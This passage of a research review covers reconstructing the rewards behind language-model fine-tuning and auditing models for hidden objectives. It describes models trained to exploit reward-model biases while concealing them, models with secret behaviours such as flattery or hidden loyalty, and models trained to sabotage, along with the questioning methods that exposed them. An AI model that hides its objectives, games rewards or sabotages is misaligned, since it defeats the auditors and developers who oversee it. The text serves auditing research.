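Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, first tried this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover it. They reconstructed the reward with one layer of weights on top of the original model's internal representation of a text. They adjusted the weights until non-toxic sentences scored higher than toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for pairs in the wrong order.

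The reconstructed rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one, slightly better than the true reward. A perfect copy of the true reward would have made the same mistakes as the original, so this accuracy measures how well the reconstructed rewards detect toxicity and only indirectly whether they match the reward used in training. The researchers also sorted the sentences by toxicity before fitting the reward, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which quality to sort by.

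They then retrained the earlier models on the reconstructed rewards. The smaller model's chance of writing a toxic continuation fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the true reward. The larger model's fell from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent under the true reward. The match for the larger model is weak evidence, because the true reward had hardly changed that model and there was little to reproduce.

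Eight of the 60 versions saved while fitting the smaller model's reward classified sentences about equally accurately, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. Part of this variety may only reflect a constant added to every score, which is harmless. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference. However, the model was trained with a single reward, so versions with meaningful differences can't all be correct.

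Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to narrow the set of possible rewards by concentrating on pairs that the reconstruction gets wrong or scores almost equally. They require a larger gap between the two scores in these pairs, and prove that this makes the set smaller. But the requirement rules out hardly any rankings unless something limits the size of the scores. If a reward already puts these pairs in the right order, multiplying all its scores can make the gaps as large as required.

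### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. They turn each response o into a list of features φ(o), taken from a language model's internal state, and define its reward as θ·φ(o), where θ is a list of unknown weights. They apply the Bradley–Terry rule as if a judge had preferred the trained model's response to the earlier model's. Each weight starts with a bell curve centred on zero, and each pair of responses makes some values of the weights more plausible and others less so.

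Suppose training made every answer both politer and shorter, by the same amount. From the pairs we can then infer the sum of the weights on politeness and brevity, but not how to divide it between them. A weight of 2 on politeness and 0 on brevity fits exactly as well as 0 and 2, so the distribution over the weights should stay wide until we see a pair in which the politer answer is longer.

Bou and colleagues divide their evidence into five rounds and use the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. They track how much the distribution shrinks and take shrinkage as a sign that fewer rewards remain possible.

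This sign can mislead, because the approximation also treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent of the others. Suppose each of our two weights starts with a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence fixes their sum to within about 0.1. The true standard deviation of each weight is still about 0.7, but the approximation gives 0.1. The approximate distribution has shrunk a great deal, but we still can't tell whether the training favoured politeness or brevity.

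They tested the method on models trained with either a toxicity classifier or a reward model for helpfulness. The first row below gives the share of pairs in which the inferred reward scored the trained model's answer higher; guessing would give 50 per cent. The second gives the AUROC for single texts, the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

| | Toxicity, Llama 1B | Toxicity, Llama 8B | Helpfulness, Llama 1B | Helpfulness, Llama 8B |
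|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order (%) | 75.2 | 77.3 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| AUROC for single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The larger model made toxicity clearly easier to recover but made almost no difference to helpfulness, which is harder to define.

The distribution also provides a warning. If plausible rewards disagree strongly about a response, an auditor shouldn't trust the average. Bou and colleagues put irrelevant keywords into some prompts and found that this disagreement picked out the affected responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. A toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the disagreement and a response's distance from the training data, but this follows almost automatically from the method. With independent weights, the variance of the reward is

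Σᵢ σᵢ²φᵢ(o)²

where σᵢ is the uncertainty about weight i, and the features are scaled so that their average is zero. The variance therefore grows as a response becomes more unusual. It gives no warning about an ordinary-looking response that the inferred reward confidently gets wrong.

Finally, Bou and colleagues went back to the earlier version of the 1B model and trained it on the inferred toxicity reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by breaking off into fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became less toxic at about the same rate as under the true reward. Yet the first-round reward had ordered 76.0 per cent of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 75.2 per cent after five rounds. Accuracy on pairs therefore couldn't be used to tell which reward was safe to train on. They report this retraining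 only for toxicity, so we don't know whether the helpfulness reward would be safe to train on.

### Picking out the trained model's answer

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, turn the inference into a guessing game. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier model, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The network gives each answer a score R, and the probability it assigns to answer i is

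P(i) = exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

The scores that make the best guesses are the reward we are looking for. The formula for penalised fine-tuning gives the trained model's probability for an answer as the earlier model's probability times exp(R)/Z, where R is the reward in units of the penalty strength β. The normalising term Z can't be calculated directly, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, but the game doesn't require us to calculate it.

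The earlier example shows why. Training raised answer A from 20 to 40.5 per cent and lowered B from 80 to 59.5 per cent. Suppose we see A and B and know only that one came from the trained model and the other from the earlier model. The chance that the trained model writes A and the earlier model writes B is 0.405 × 0.80 = 0.324. The chance of the reverse is 0.595 × 0.20 = 0.119. The first is about 2.72 times as likely. This ratio is e¹, and the exponent equals the difference of 1 between the rewards for A and B.

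In symbols, with π₀ for the earlier model's probabilities, the two chances are

π₀(A) π₀(B) exp(R(A)) / Z

π₀(A) π₀(B) exp(R(B)) / Z

Each chance contains Z once, because exactly one of the answers came from the trained model, and also contains the earlier model's probabilities for both answers. These factors cancel when we divide one chance by the other, which leaves only the rewards. The same thing happens with five answers. As with the Bradley–Terry rule, we can't use the scores to compare answers to different prompts.

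Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on each of five existing reward models and compared the reconstructed rewards with the true ones. They report a correlation of 0.89, which matches the average of the ordinary correlations. The rank correlations ran from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards and had GPT-4 compare them with the models trained on the true rewards. The new models won 48 per cent of the time on average, and the worst of the five won 45.8 per cent.

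They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into features and looked for those responsible for reward hacking. This step needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking. They flagged a feature if it raised the reward on those examples and its average contribution was more than two standard deviations above its usual one. For a model that wrote needlessly long answers, they flagged 22 features, which GPT-4o labelled as elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding.

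The total contribution of the flagged features distinguished hacked answers from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 for three kinds of hacking. The reward used in training and simple rules, such as checking an answer's length, scored between 0.58 and 0.79. The method learns what to look for from examples of hacking, although Beigi and colleagues say that it finds these patterns without being told. They acknowledge elsewhere that relying on examples limits its use against kinds of hacking nobody has anticipated.

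Their better evidence comes from changing the reward. When they trained an overcautious model further with a penalty on the flagged features, it refused 8.2 per cent of harmless requests instead of 23.4 per cent, and still refused about as many harmful ones. The flagged features were clearly involved in the unwanted refusals, even if their labels are wrong.

### What a good match leaves open

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the reward and did the training themselves, because otherwise they couldn't have checked whether the inferred reward was right. This made the task unusually easy, since they had the model from immediately before the training and knew that a single reward had produced the change. A commercial model may have learned from several rewards in turn, and an outsider may not have a suitable earlier version of it.

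A high correlation with the true reward also doesn't guarantee an accurate description of what the agent does, which is what an auditor needs. The corridor agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching a coin but learned to go right. A method that infers a reward for reaching the coin has reconstructed the training correctly but misdescribes what the agent does when the coin moves. Inferring a reward for going right would describe the agent better, even though that reward would correlate poorly with the true one in new corridors.

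The guessing game also produces a reward even when none was used in training, because it estimates how much more likely each answer is under one model than under the other, which it can do for almost any two models. Christian and colleagues calculated a similar reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, though nobody made Llama by training Gemma on it. A model that had only imitated human text would also appear to have a reward. Beigi and colleagues concede that several rewards can produce the same behaviour, and say they need only one that explains the change between the two models.

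Reproducing the trained model's behaviour doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct either. Beigi and colleagues also made a copy using Direct Preference Optimization, which builds no separate reward, with the trained model's answers as the preferred ones. That copy won 49.6 per cent of comparisons with the original, slightly more than the 48.1 per cent won by the copy from their own method.

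A reward that fits the sampled answers can also fail badly on others. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) inferred a reward from answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and children as examples of good behaviour. The reward used eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. When they trained a Qwen model on this fixed reward, its answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the examples averaged 532. By the end of training, a randomly chosen example scored higher on this reward than a randomly chosen Qwen answer only 7.6 per cent of the time.

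Because the features had names, Wiliński and colleagues could see that the reward favoured length. Regularly refitting the reward to the model's latest answers kept their average length near 648 tokens. Against the starting model, the version trained with refitting won 85.8 per cent of comparisons, and the version trained on the fixed reward won 58.1 per cent. Refitting works well for a developer, but an auditor who wants to know what reward a finished model learned from can't use it.

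A trained model's values also depend on the model it started from. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. From the answers, they inferred how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right balance of the two. They followed eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The preference data shifted these weights, but differences between the starting models persisted and seemed to matter more. If we inferred a reward from a finished model's answers alone, we could easily credit its reward training with values it already had. The methods above reduce this problem by comparing the model with its earlier version.

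### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested auditors by giving them a model whose objective its trainers knew but the auditors didn't. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise and repeats the training on Llama 3.3 70B. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so.

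Four teams investigated the original model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that three of them had the model's weights and samples of its training data. With the weights, auditors can examine a model's internal features as well as its answers, and the training data may contain direct clues to the objective.

Two methods of questioning got the original model to reveal something about the biases. When researchers had it write the user's next message, 1.2 per cent of the samples did so. When they had it continue a description of an assistant behaving strangely, 11.4 per cent did. Neither method worked on the replica once it had learned to resist questioning.

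The replica also provides evidence, missing from the reward reconstructions, that a single aim may explain the model's habits. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to exploit all but five of the biases, and it exploited those five as well. We could have predicted this from an aim of pleasing reward models, but not from a list of the habits the model had practised. They also found an internal feature that was active when the model exploited several quite different biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests that one mechanism produces the separate habits, although in the original Llama model the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects.

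Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because people can't take part again once they know the answer, and because auditors differ in skill (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, to examine 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and had learned not to admit it. The investigator could make ten guesses.

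The investigator found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58.0 per cent of the time with its best tool, which had a second AI write varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than this tool, and sparse autoencoders helped very little. A stronger investigator might make better use of such tools, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator failed to use.

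In *AuditBench*, the training method also affected how easy a behaviour was to find. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned from examples. An audit that works on models trained one way may therefore fail on models trained differently.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another blind test at Anthropic, with three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human auditor with an AI assistant classified all five correctly within two hours, but the assistant's own report and scores identified only one saboteur. Individual transcripts contained evidence against the other two, but it disappeared when the assistant averaged over about 2,100 of them. The test was fairly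 easy because these models hadn't learned to hide what they were doing.

An inferred reward could lose the same kind of information, because fitting it also averages over many prompts. If a model behaves differently on one prompt in a thousand, a reward that doesn't explain its behaviour on that prompt will fit almost as well as one that does.

### Telling an objective from a summary

An inferred reward might be a model's objective or only a summary of its past answers. To tell which, we need to test the model in situations where the two predict different behaviour. Suppose a model has become less toxic, and two inferred rewards explain the change equally well. One penalises hostility, and the other penalises any word on a list of rude terms. They give different scores to an insult in polite language and to a news report that quotes a slur. An auditor should write down what each reward predicts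 for prompts that could elicit such responses before running the model.

The best candidate reward should also predict the model's new answers better than a method that contains no objective, such as a second model trained to imitate the first one's recorded answers. If the imitator predicts the new answers just as well, the inferred reward adds only a more convenient description.

Blind tests would show how often the method finds objectives that aren't there. *AuditBench* has suitable models, because their designers know what they trained into each one and the model they started from is public. An auditor could apply the guessing game to these models and to others trained only on ordinary conversations, without knowing which were which. A useful method would identify the hidden behaviours without reporting equally convincing ones for the ordinary models. None of the 13 sets of tools in *AuditBench*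 infers a reward, so the comparison would be new.

The features that Beigi and colleagues found belong to the network that reconstructs the reward, not to the trained language model. That network may have a feature for padding because padding helps it recognise the trained model's answers, even if the trained model has no such feature. To get evidence from inside the trained model, researchers would need to find a matching representation there, change it, and check that the model's choices on unfamiliar tasks change as the inferred reward predicts.

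Researchers could also block the model's usual way of earning reward. Suppose a model writes long answers because its reward model scored them highly, and a user limits it to fifty words. If padding was only a habit, the model will write less. If the model chooses its answers to score highly, it should look for something else that the reward model scores highly and that fits into fifty words, even if training never rewarded it for doing so.
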